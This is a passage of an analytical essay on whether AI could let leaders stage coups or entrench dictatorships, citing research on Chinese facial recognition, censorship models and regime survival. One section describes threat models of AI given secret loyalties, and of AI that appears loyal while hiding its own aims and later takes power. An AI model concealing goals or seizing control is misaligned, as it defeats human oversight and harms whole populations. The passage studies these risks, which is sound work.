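In another scenario, a company leader has no army to take over and must build one. The company's AI automates AI research, then other office work and finally physical work, until it has replaced every employee. It produces years' worth of inventions in months. The company spends trillions of dollars from investors and customers on factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones that neutralise key military and government officials. The chief executive then claims to be acting head of state, while thousands of drones patrol the capital.

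Building a private army is normally almost impossible to keep secret, because it takes many people a long time. If robots did all the work, there would be nobody to inform the police. The robots would have to be much better than existing ones, though price may not be the main obstacle. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour in 2025, and that mass production could reduce this to less than $1.

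Even so, the scenario requires a government to remain passive for an implausibly long time. Factories on that scale need land, electricity, raw materials and permits, all of which officials can monitor and withhold. The government could nationalise the company or station inspectors in its factories long before the drones were built. Even a company that controlled the capital would have to deal with nuclear forces, regional governments and foreign allies, none of which would have much reason to recognise its leader as head of state.

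In a third scenario, the head of a government AI project gives its systems a secret loyalty, and the army then buys weapons that those systems helped to design. The plotter doesn't need factories, because someone else has built and paid for the army. But the plan fails if even one competent auditor finds the loyalty in time.

Historical coup success rates are of very little use for estimating a company leader's chances of taking power, because Powell and Thyne count only attempts by people within the state. A head of state starts with legal authority and an existing army, and has to remove the checks on both. A takeover by a head of state looks more likely than one by a company leader, at least in a country with an alert government.

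### Enforcers who shirk or change sides

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that better surveillance does not solve the problem of enforcement. AI can show a ruler what people are doing, but someone still has to coerce them, and a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. Lian expects the burdens on autocrats to grow in unexpected ways.

China has already tried to use software to control its officials. Gunitsky describes a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from over 150 state databases and flagged 8,700 officials for suspected embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, apparently because it worked too well. The system could identify disloyal or corrupt officials, but the regime still needed officials to run the country, and they had enough power to get rid of the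 system.

The sociologist Han Zhang has found evidence that monitoring can nevertheless make enforcers more reliable. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes how his team studied 51,611 Chinese procurement contracts and looked at tools for monitoring "grid workers", who keep watch on households and mediate disputes. These workers must now carry phones that track their movements, and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that introduced such monitoring had significantly fewer protests.

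Zhang concludes that the Chinese government has solved the problem of shirking, but the evidence covers only routine work in ordinary times. A phone can show that a grid worker has walked the assigned route, but not whether a soldier would shoot at a crowd of neighbours. Even so, Zhang's finding weakens Lian's argument, because if local workers do their jobs, many protests never grow large enough to test a soldier's loyalty.

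Other researchers also expect technology to make disobedience harder. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, notes that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot see everything they think and do. AI that combines scattered records lets illiberal leaders identify and punish disloyal officials in large numbers. The United States Institute of Peace report *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) found that digital technology was reducing protesters' opportunities to win over a regime's supporters. Monitoring still makes mistakes. Lian shows in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that a regime can miss fewer real threats only by accusing more innocent people.

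#### Could robots and drones do the enforcing?

Rulers would not need to watch their enforcers if they could replace them with machines. According to Gunitsky, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters are not real people, and was pleased that they need no salary. Such presenters also will not protest on air, as a Russian television employee did in 2022 when she walked onto a live broadcast with an anti-war sign. A Russian minister has suggested that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

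These are mostly plans, and they concern desk jobs. Weber (2025) writes in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that China's ruling party wants to automate physical work too, with AI running surveillance through drones, vehicles and humanoid robots and few people involved. Machines like these, if armed, could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. That kind of refusal is the most dangerous to a ruler, because the outcome of a revolution often depends on whether troops will fire.

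But machines need people to build, repair and retrain them. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier call these people "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and eventually sold the throne to the highest bidder. Engineers decide which threats the ruler's software flags and what the ruler sees. In a revolt, they could delay a warning by a few hours or let a recognition system fail, and a ruler without technical training might not notice. When IT workers began to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government tried to keep them by deferring their conscription, subsidising their mortgages and exempting their employers from taxes.

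Most autocracies would also depend on foreigners, because they cannot build the most advanced AI themselves. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the UAE's huge datacentre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026, an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler whose police relied on one of them would have had to do without it during that time. Gunitsky notes that rulers have long hired foreign guards because foreigners have no local allies to conspire with, but unlike American AI companies, those guards were not usually subject to a superpower's orders.

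A ruler who depended on a few hundred engineers would not necessarily be less secure than one who depended on a hundred thousand soldiers. The ruler could pay the engineers lavishly, hold their families hostage and watch them constantly. But each engineer would have far more power than a soldier, and the ruler would find their work much harder to judge.

How much this matters in the long run depends on whether AI can maintain itself. Gunitsky thinks it will need engineers for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced it would soon be fully autonomous. Davidson and his co-authors assume AI that can do both the soldiers' and the engineers' jobs. If they are right about that, the last group that could betray the ruler disappears. Lian's objection is therefore strong against AI like that of 2026, but much weaker against AGI, which by definition could do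 both jobs.

A ruler would still have to survive the transition. Human soldiers would guard the warehouses where the first robots arrived, and their officers would know what the robots were for. People who expect to lose their power have a strong reason to act while they still have it, as the officials who defeated Zero Trust did. A careful ruler would automate slowly and describe each step as modernisation, which would cause less alarm but give opponents more time.

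### AI that refuses orders or escapes control

Rulers may also overestimate how obedient their AI will be. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, warns in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that China may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control the technology. Control could fail because the AI refuses an order, malfunctions, or has aims of its own, and these failures would have very different consequences.

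It would be best for everyone except the ruler if the machines refused to obey. Companies already train models to refuse harmful requests and publish documents, known as model specs, that describe how the models should behave. In 2025, Forethought judged that these rules did not address coups, because models were still too weak to help plotters much. It proposed that AI systems follow the law, refuse to help anyone get around a company's security and refuse to give other systems hidden loyalties. It also proposed that no single person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup.

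Even good rules could fail. People look for flaws in computer systems both to repair them and to attack them, so a model may be unable to tell which its user intends. Some ways of seeking power, such as political lobbying, are legal, and a plot could consist of many requests that each look innocent. People can still trick models into breaking their rules. Most importantly, rules restrain those who use a model much more than those who train it. AI companies keep versions with few safeguards for their own staff, and a leader with enough authority could demand one or order a new model without the inconvenient rules.

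A dispute in 2026 showed how a government may respond when a developer sets limits. Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Trump administration declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, according to *From Oversight to Coercion*, a Homeland Security News Wire commentary by a philosopher strongly critical of the administration. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that a federal appeals court later upheld the designation, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Another court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

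In this case a company refused, not an AI system, and nobody was asking for help with a coup. But the government could get around a model's refusals in the same way, by buying a different model. A rule against helping anyone seize power therefore gives much less protection if only one developer adopts it. The dispute also showed that switching takes time. A week after the ban, the American military was still using Anthropic's model to select targets in Iran, according to Homeland Security News Wire. If every capable model refused to help, a plotter would have to train a new one, which would take longer and involve more people.

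A malfunction could also stop a coup. If the plotters' robots misidentified targets or stopped working when someone jammed their signals, the coup could fail and leave the old government in place. Plotters cannot fully test their machines beforehand without revealing the plot.

The most worrying failure would be AI that appears loyal but has aims of its own, since a leader would be less likely to rely on AI that was obviously disloyal. Forethought argues that failed alignment would not prevent a coup in this case, because the leader would trust the AI and use it to seize power. The AI would later take power from the leader and rule a country whose courts, parliament and human army were already gone.

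This reply is persuasive against anyone who takes comfort in the idea that dictators may be unable to control their AI. But it applies only to AI that is capable enough to rule and patient enough to wait. Less capable AI with odd aims might just cause the plot to fail. Rule by AI also wouldn't give the original plotter lasting power. In Karnofsky's terms, misuse would have turned into an accident. The human dictator would not rule permanently, but only because AI had taken power, which would be terrible too. A regime that survives its first years faces a separate problem if its AI system's goals drift slowly over centuries.

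### Opposition from everyone who would lose

Almost everyone would lose from such a takeover, including many of the plotters' own allies, so one might expect almost everyone to unite against it. Davidson and his co-authors point out that a leader with a loyal AI workforce could replace even the people who helped stage the coup. A general or an engineer who understood this would have good reason to refuse to help. Potential plotters also risk somebody else seizing power first, which gives even the most powerful people a reason to support safeguards.

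Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, accepts that power is still widely distributed, but thinks common opposition could fail because events may move too fast and people may be too confused or distracted to resist.

Courts, legislatures and newspapers work at human speed, so they may be too slow to check a ruler who uses AI. Hadshar argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that checks and balances developed over centuries may not carry over to a world where AI does most of the work. Forethought estimates that advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. If so, a court that took three weeks to hear an urgent case might rule on a situation that no longer existed.

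Confusion would keep opponents from acting together. Coups often succeed by convincing people that they have already succeeded, so nobody wants to resist alone. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it and have it tell all of them at once that the army supports the coup and resistance is pointless. Each officer might have opposed the coup if the others had, but none can find out what the others think.

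A small group might not need a coup to take power if the public were distracted. Hadshar describes a future in which Americans grow rich from AI and vote for whichever candidate offers them the most. Elections continue, but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Because they are richer, many people might not feel that they have lost anything. This challenges the objection's assumption that the losers would know they had lost.

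The record of ordinary coups supports Hadshar on the first two points. About half of coup attempts succeed, although most citizens probably gain nothing from them, which suggests that a shared interest in resisting is often not enough. But speed and distraction would help in different kinds of takeover. A takeover too fast for the courts to stop would be hard to ignore, while one that went unnoticed because people were growing richer would take years, during which journalists, rival companies and foreign governments could work out what was happening. Confusion is the more general problem because it could help a plotter in either case.

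A coup can fail because one officer refuses to move a battalion or one engineer warns the government in time. Replacing such people with machines would weaken resistance more than deceiving the public would, so the best time to stop a would-be dictator may be during the transition to an automated army and civil service.

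## What AI surveillance, censorship and propaganda do for autocracies

Even a ruler with obedient enforcers needs to know whom to target. Autocracies use AI to watch people, censor what they write and influence what they believe. The best evidence is about surveillance and comes from Chinese police forces that bought facial-recognition software in the 2010s.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

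In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether unrest leads the police to buy AI and whether the AI then reduces unrest. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. The episodes included protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. They then searched 2,997,105 Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 makers of facial-recognition AI. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

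Simply comparing cities would be misleading because the police buy the most AI where they expect unrest, so a city with a lot of AI might also have a lot of protest even if the AI worked well. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. Thunder or heavy rain affects whether people protest, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, but it is not in itself an obvious reason for the police to buy facial recognition. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather variables and their combinations.

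Unrest led police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, was one standard deviation higher than usual, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. (A standard deviation measures how widely a figure typically varies.) The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 when the researchers counted only unrest predicted from the weather. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more after it, which suggests that the police were reacting to events.

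To see whether the AI worked, the researchers compared prefectures that had weather favourable to unrest but different amounts of police AI from earlier purchases. Their main estimate is roughly:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (stock of police AI)

The stock of AI is measured in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average stock, favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92. With one standard deviation more AI, it raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was at least half where the police had bought AI together with high-resolution cameras, but cameras without AI had no such effect.

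Two checks make it more likely that the AI was responsible. Prefectures whose hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought facial recognition saw no significant reduction, so the result doesn't just reflect modern or well-run local government. Past unrest also didn't change the effect of the weather.

The estimate is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about half, although the effect becomes somewhat clearer when the researchers allow for local income, population and government revenue together. Because the stock of AI was not random, as the weather was, some unmeasured difference between prefectures could explain part of the result. The unrest was also mostly local. A police force that can discourage a demonstration about unpaid wages may not be able to stop a revolution, and people who stay at home may be just as angry as before. Beraja and colleagues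 say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

#### Gains for the companies

Repression also helped the companies that supplied the technology for it. A firm that won its first police contract after a period of high unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half the additional products were for commercial customers. These firms also became roughly three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts bring money and access to large amounts of government data, which a firm can use to develop other products. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that competitors without contracts lost out.

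Economists have often expected autocracies to fall behind in technology because inventors fear that the state will seize what they create. In this industry, though, the regime's spending on control funded innovation that improved its control. But most of the new products and major upgrades the researchers counted were small advances, so a police force that buys a lot of facial recognition does not necessarily help its country build the most advanced AI.

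The study also predates the wide use of chatbots, since its data end in 2020. The software it covers matches faces but cannot read a conversation or write a police report. Newer systems can do much more, so the study probably understates what surveillance could achieve, though we can't estimate from it by how much.

### What later studies add

Two later studies look beyond China.

In *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, Chu, Chang and Lin (2025) conclude that progress in AI and in information and communication technology has held back democracy over the past ten years. They consider both rulers and civil society as users of the technology, so their result concerns which side gained more. The result is limited as evidence about AI because the study combines AI with other digital technology, and many other things happened to democracies in those ten years.

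Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six systems in detail:

| System | Country |
|---|---|
| Flock Safety's licence-plate readers | United States |
| Live facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands |
| Lavender | Israel |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China |
| Sfera | Russia |

They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found the same features in both, in varying combinations. Governments combined administrative data and used it for policing or political punishment. Regulation left gaps, and staff who were supposed to check the AI's output often didn't follow the rules for doing so. Some systems recorded traits that identified members of vulnerable groups. Splitting a system between many organisations did not necessarily make it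 safer, because each could leave responsibility to the others.

The comparison is qualitative and relies on public information about secretive systems. It does not measure whether any of them reduced opposition, but it suggests that an elected leader who wanted to dismantle a democracy could start with tools the police already had.

### The dictator's dilemma

In December 1989, Romanian party officials assembled a crowd in Bucharest to cheer the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. The crowd jeered, video shows his surprise, and he was dead four days later. In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the problem behind such surprises the "dictator's dilemma": the more people fear a ruler, the less they say what they think, and the less the ruler knows about possible threats.

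Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, agree that repression hides discontent but question whether it makes rulers less secure. In their mathematical model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular, but both see how the public behaves. People always cheer a popular ruler, and they are more likely to cheer an unpopular one when repression is higher. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise the security forces, which is easier in a more repressive state. The opposition decides whether to challenge, and wins only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised.

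If p is the probability that the ruler is popular before anyone sees the crowd, then after it cheers the probability is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose a ruler has a 30 percent chance of being popular, and the opposition will challenge if it thinks the ruler is more likely unpopular than popular. In a mild regime where q is 0.2, cheering raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 68 percent, so the opposition does not challenge and the ruler is safe without mobilising troops. In a harsher regime where q is 0.8, cheering raises the chance to only 35 percent, so the opposition will challenge. The ruler can then pay for troops he may not need, or save the money and survive only if the cheers were sincere.

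Wintrobe's dilemma is real for this second ruler. But as repression increases further, mobilising troops becomes so easy that the ruler does it every time and always survives, despite knowing very little about public opinion. Rulers are in the most danger at intermediate levels of repression, where people are too frightened for their applause to indicate real support, but keeping troops on the streets is still difficult.

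Partly rigged elections can also help a ruler. In the example, the ruler's best plan is an election that a popular ruler always wins and an unpopular one wins about 54 percent of the time. A victory is then just convincing enough to deter the opposition, and the ruler's chance of surviving without troops doubles from 35 to 70 percent. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), the published version of the model, concludes that manipulating information in this way can allow a regime to be more repressive. An earlier version (Gehlbach and Luo, 2022) argued that the dilemma disappears if a dictator can adjust punishments to produce any desired level of self-censorship.

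In this model, AI could help a ruler by making mobilisation take fewer resources, which would move more regimes into the safe zone at the top. It could also let the ruler learn privately what people think, while the opposition could still judge only by the cheering crowd. The model does not include such private knowledge, but a ruler who had it could use troops only when they were needed.

In the model, very repressive rulers can survive without knowing what people think, but this result assumes that mobilisation always works. A real army might refuse to fire, so the result applies to rulers whose security forces are loyal and strong enough.

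### Why censorship makes AI censors less accurate

Whether a ruler can use AI to find out what people think depends on what the AI can learn from them. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, reports that Yang scored the posts for political sensitivity using a real model from a Chinese social media company.

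The AI became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. According to Yang's summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the drop was larger in times of crisis, when people reveal what they really think. This would be expected if the AI had learned from people who were careful about what they wrote. It would have seen few examples of open dissent, and so would recognise it poorly in a crisis, when the regime most needs to censor it.

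More of the same data hardly improved the censorship model, but posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where China's censors had no control, improved it significantly. Yang warns in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data also flow from autocracies to democracies, so that censorship and propaganda can influence AI developed in democracies.

#### The limits of automated censorship

China's censors already act quickly on topics they recognise. In September 2025, a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, reports that a WeChat user sent a colleague a private joke about Xi and immortality. The message appeared on the user's computer but disappeared from their phone and never reached the colleague. Companies also sell censorship systems. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in another article called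 *AI-tocracy*, analysed one from a leading Chinese company.

But people keep inventing puns, euphemisms and symbols that are new to the software. In 2022, protesters against China's covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, says such inventions are why platforms still pay people to judge ambiguous cases after AI has scanned the posts. He thinks it is unclear whether AI has reduced China's spending on domestic security, which a Taiwanese institute estimated at 1.33 trillion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1.19 trillion.

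Law sees less benefit in foreign data than Farrell does. Political slang on Weibo can differ greatly from what Chinese speakers write on Western platforms, and Law cites simulations in which foreign posts did not make up for the bias in domestic ones. The two accounts are compatible, since foreign posts could greatly improve an AI censor without making it as good as one trained on honest domestic speech.

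Yang's experiment is now old, however, and its model had to learn from examples what was sensitive. A modern language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text from many countries, including the kind of foreign data that improved Yang's censor. The government can tell it in a sentence what to suppress, and it may be able to work out a new pun from the context. It would still have difficulty interpreting a symbol with no established meaning, but a protest has to spread its symbols widely to succeed, and the model could learn what they mean within hours.

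Surveillance can also use data other than speech, since people who never write a critical word still travel, buy things and meet others. The authoritarian data problem is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI trained on censored posts can tell what a population thinks, but a weaker reason to doubt that a regime with many kinds of data could find its opponents.

A dictatorship that ruled the whole world would no longer get uncensored writing from abroad. It could keep old archives, but they would become less useful as language and grievances changed. In this respect, it might know its subjects less well than China's government knows its own.

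### The calibration dilemma

An AI system that looks for future opponents gives each person a score, and somebody must decide how high a score counts as suspicious. If the threshold is low, the regime accuses many innocent people, but raising it means missing more real opponents. Jason Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

The problem is severe because active opponents are rare. Imagine a country of 10 million adults, 10,000 of whom are organising against the regime. A detector catches 95 percent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It finds 9,500 organisers, but it also flags 99,900 innocent people, so under 9 percent of those flagged are organisers. The picture changes if the detector makes fewer false accusations:

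| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Organisers caught | Innocents flagged | Organisers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 9,500 | 9,990 | 48.7 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 9,500 | 999 | 90.5 percent |

#### Would better AI solve it?

Anastasopoulos and Lian say it would not, and that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. This is too strong, because the arithmetic requires only that a detector have a very low false-alarm rate, and the table shows how much a lower rate would help. A ruler might achieve it by using a second detector to check everyone the first one flags. If each wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent people and the detectors' mistakes were unrelated, only 0.01 percent of innocent people would be flagged by both. The two detectors together would still catch about 90 percent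 of the organisers.

In practice, their mistakes would overlap. A journalist who meets dissidents for work, or a student who reads banned books out of curiosity, would look suspicious to both. Better AI might distinguish such people from organisers by considering far more evidence on each person. Human analysts can do this too, but Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that alerts pile up while the analysts work. AI that could investigate like a good detective would remove that bottleneck.

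Their other two arguments don't depend on rarity. Once people know what the system looks for, they change their behaviour by leaving their phones at home or using coded language. Officials also distort the data. They may hide unrest to look competent or exaggerate threats to look vigilant. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly switched the covid health codes of bank depositors to red to stop them travelling to a protest.

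Better AI would reduce these problems without ending them. It could retrain faster as people adapted and send information straight from cameras to the capital, bypassing local officials. But it would still have to predict what people might do from what they had already done, so it would have little to detect if someone had told nobody about a plan or had not yet made one.

Facial recognition may also discourage protest without predicting who will rebel. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone already on file, and people who expect cameras to recognise them have a reason to stay away. This would help to explain why facial recognition seems to have reduced unrest in China even though nobody has shown that it can identify future rebels.

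#### What if the ruler doesn't mind punishing innocent people?

A sufficiently ruthless ruler could remove 95 percent of the organisers by arresting all 109,400 people the detector flagged, about 1 percent of the adult population. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that mistaken arrests create grievances and show people that obedience will not keep them safe.

That lesson holds only because regimes search repeatedly. In a single search, an organiser would face a 95 percent chance of arrest and everyone else a 1 percent chance, so obedience would still be much safer. But if the regime searched every month and its errors fell on people at random, an innocent person would have an 11 percent chance of arrest within a year and a 45 percent chance within five years. Few families would escape, and people with nothing to lose might join the opposition. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the five-year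 risk would be only 0.6 percent, so ruthless repression works best when surveillance is accurate.

A less brutal ruler could watch anyone the system flags more closely. Innocent people might never find out, so there would be little backlash. Since AI lowers the cost of surveillance, this seems a more practical way to handle false alarms than mass arrests.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's cases don't fully settle the matter. During the pandemic, China gave people a green, yellow or red code that determined where they could go. Anger at these and other restrictions grew into nationwide protests in November 2022, and the government abruptly eased the restrictions on 7 December. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings "threshold whiplash". But the codes were meant to detect infection, not dissent, and years of lockdowns would have angered people even without false alarms. The government also stayed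 in power and detained some protesters.

Iran installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but many women continued to break it. In January 2026, millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The regime survived by killing perhaps more than 30,000 people. Its surveillance had not deterred the uprising or made violence unnecessary. AI could become much more capable than Iran's cameras were, but the case shows that a regime can keep power with far less than total control.

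Fear of AI surveillance can also control people more effectively than the surveillance itself. People censor themselves if they think AI is monitoring everything, even when it isn't. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They expect the bluff to fail once enough people have seen the AI make mistakes. That is plausible for existing systems, but the bluff will last longer if the systems keep improving.

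### Can AI indoctrinate a population?

The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that governments could use machine learning to find out what people want and then manipulate it, as Farrell recounts. A ruler who made his subjects sincerely loyal in this way would not need to search for traitors. Farrell is sceptical, partly because a government that silences open criticism has few ways to find out when its data or software is wrong.

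AI could also make propaganda more personal. A state could require every pupil to discuss politics with a patient and well-informed AI tutor for years. But changing someone's view of an economic policy is much easier than making them loyal to a government that has arrested their brother. People also have reason to distrust an official chatbot, and their own experience of prices, police and hospitals would keep contradicting its claims.

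A dictatorship can also silence opposing views and punish disbelief. Gitmez and Sonin (2023) show in a theoretical model that repression can make propaganda more effective. Harsher punishment makes it easier to persuade opponents to stay quiet, and removing the most sceptical citizens leaves an audience that is easier to influence. The model covers behaviour as well as belief, so it does not show that frightened people would become devoted to their ruler.

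Chatbots also give censors a subtler tool than deletion. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that Weibo has built the Chinese model DeepSeek into its service, where it answers searches on certain topics with the official line. Readers can't tell from a fluent answer that someone is hiding something, as they can from a deleted post. Over a generation, controlling what people can find out may matter more than persuading them.

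### Opponents can use AI too

Some people expect AI to weaken dictatorships because a dissident can ask a chatbot to explain a banned subject, translate foreign news or draft a leaflet. In *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, Truex describes the hope that tools such as ChatGPT and Claude will empower citizens because these tools are hard to censor. AI could also help opponents invent code words faster than censors can learn them, or find weaknesses in the police's software.

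The state usually has more data and computing power than its opponents. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Leveraging AI for Democracy* (2024) points out that governments and large companies have privileged access to big datasets, which gives them an edge in building their own AI applications. A dissident group with the same model as the police still lacks the country's tax records, camera footage and phone locations, and it has fewer chips.

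Opponents also take greater risks when they use AI. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the most capable systems often run on a company's servers, so activists have to send the company sensitive information and may lose access without warning. Open-weight models avoid this if a group can run them on its own machines, but many come from companies in authoritarian countries, and outsiders cannot easily check them for hidden restrictions.

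Better AI on both sides could still change the balance between a government and its opponents. Opponents gain most from AI that helps them communicate, but they need to reach many people without being noticed. The police gain most from AI that analyses large amounts of data, and one informer or careless message may be enough to expose a network. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* is right that the outcome depends on existing institutions and the strength of civil society. An opposition that already has newspapers, unions and lawyers can use AI openly. One that has to hide will find this much harder, and a government that controls the country's datacentres and internet connections can make it harder still.

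## Why past dictatorships ended and which of those causes AI could remove

Even a ruler who can find and punish every opponent will grow old and may face richer or stronger countries. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) argued that a totalitarian regime could last much longer if it escaped these two limits.

### Caplan's totalitarian dilemma

The best-known totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century collapsed or softened within decades. Military defeat ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after less than 13 years. The Soviet regime killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is short-lived by nature or the world was lucky. If the world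 was lucky, future totalitarians could study these failures and avoid them.

Caplan focuses on the succession problem, the danger that a leader's successor will rule differently or lose control. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, he considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. A regime can groom successors who share the founder's beliefs, but it must then keep them from losing those beliefs. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian societies were obviously "richer and happier". He describes a "totalitarian dilemma" in which isolating future leaders would protect their faith but leave the country dangerously far behind its rivals.

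Mikhail Gorbachev's career fits the theory well. ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse* describes him as a fourth- or fifth-generation leader, born after the revolution, who came to power when the Soviet Union had lost a sixty-year competition with the West. Without drastic economic reform, the regime would have declined. Deng also turned to reform, and his party kept power but gave up much of what Mao had wanted.

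North Korea fits this pattern less well. It chose isolation and fell far behind a much richer and freer South Korea, yet the Kim family still rules after passing power from father to son twice. A small state with nuclear weapons can apparently live with Caplan's dilemma for generations, but a regime that wants to dominate the world can't fall behind the countries it hopes to defeat.

Caplan fears both ways out of the dilemma. A technology that solved the succession problem would let a regime keep its founder, or the founder's aims, without trusting an heir. A world government would have no richer neighbour to envy and no rival to fall behind. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, adds that people harmed by such a government could not escape by moving to another country. In the Econlib passage, Caplan put the chance of a thousand-year world totalitarian government at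 5 percent.

### How rulers and regimes have fallen

Caplan's theory is based on a few famous regimes, but political scientists have collected data on hundreds of rulers. Svolik (2012) distinguishes between threats to a dictator from the people he rules and threats from the elites he shares power with.

Elites have been the greater danger to dictators. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that coups removed 246 (66 percent) of the 374 leaders who left office irregularly. Coups also account for about a third of all exits from power in autocracies, more than any other cause, including regular handovers.

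The share of dictators ousted by coups may be falling. Military regimes made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but later fell below 10 percent, according to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, and coups are the main way such regimes change leaders. Western governments have also cut aid to countries where plotters overthrow an elected government. Future dictators may therefore have relatively more to fear from the public than past dictators did.

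A regime often survives its leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recorded when and how autocratic regimes collapsed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Only a minority of these collapses led to democracy.

Even so, autocracies rarely last for centuries. *Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) used past regime changes to simulate 100,000 political regimes. The chance that a full autocracy would survive fell below 1 percent after 287 years, compared with 1,450 years for a full democracy. The simulation assumes that the future will resemble the past, and people worried about AI dispute that assumption. But it gives a rough idea of how much AI would have to change to make an autocracy near-permanent.

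A simple calculation shows why removing one cause would not be enough. Suppose a ruler faces several independent risks of losing power, each constant over time. If technology removes a share s of the total risk, then:

new average time in power = old average time ÷ (1 − s)

The table starts from an average of 12 years, roughly the figure for authoritarian rulers.

| Share of the risk removed | Average time in power | Chance of ruling for 300 years |
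|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | less than one in a billion |
| One third (for example, all coups) | 18 years | about one in 17 million |
| 90 percent | 120 years | 8 percent |
| 99 percent | 1,200 years | 78 percent |

Real risks vary over time and depend on one another, so these numbers are only illustrative. They show that a dictator who wants to rule for centuries has to remove nearly every threat, and that removing the last few percent of risk matters most.

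### Would rulers who never aged rule forever?

A dictator's death in office seldom brings down the regime. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 percent of cases the regime was intact a year later, compared with 43 percent after other kinds of exit, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. Their article, *When Dictators Die* (2016), concludes that the resilient system a dictator built will probably survive the dictator's death.

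The study shows that succession rarely causes a quick collapse, but not that successors keep a dead ruler's aims, so it is weaker evidence against Caplan than it appears. It counts Stalin's and Mao's regimes as stable because each outlasted its ruler by more than a year, although their successors changed both profoundly. Gorbachev took over in 1985 from a leader who had died in office, and the Soviet Union lasted another six years.

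An 87 percent chance of surviving a leader's death in office is also too low to make a regime likely to last for centuries. If every leader ruled for 25 years and then died in office, a regime would face 20 successions in 500 years and have about a 6 percent chance of surviving them all.

#### Sandberg's four years

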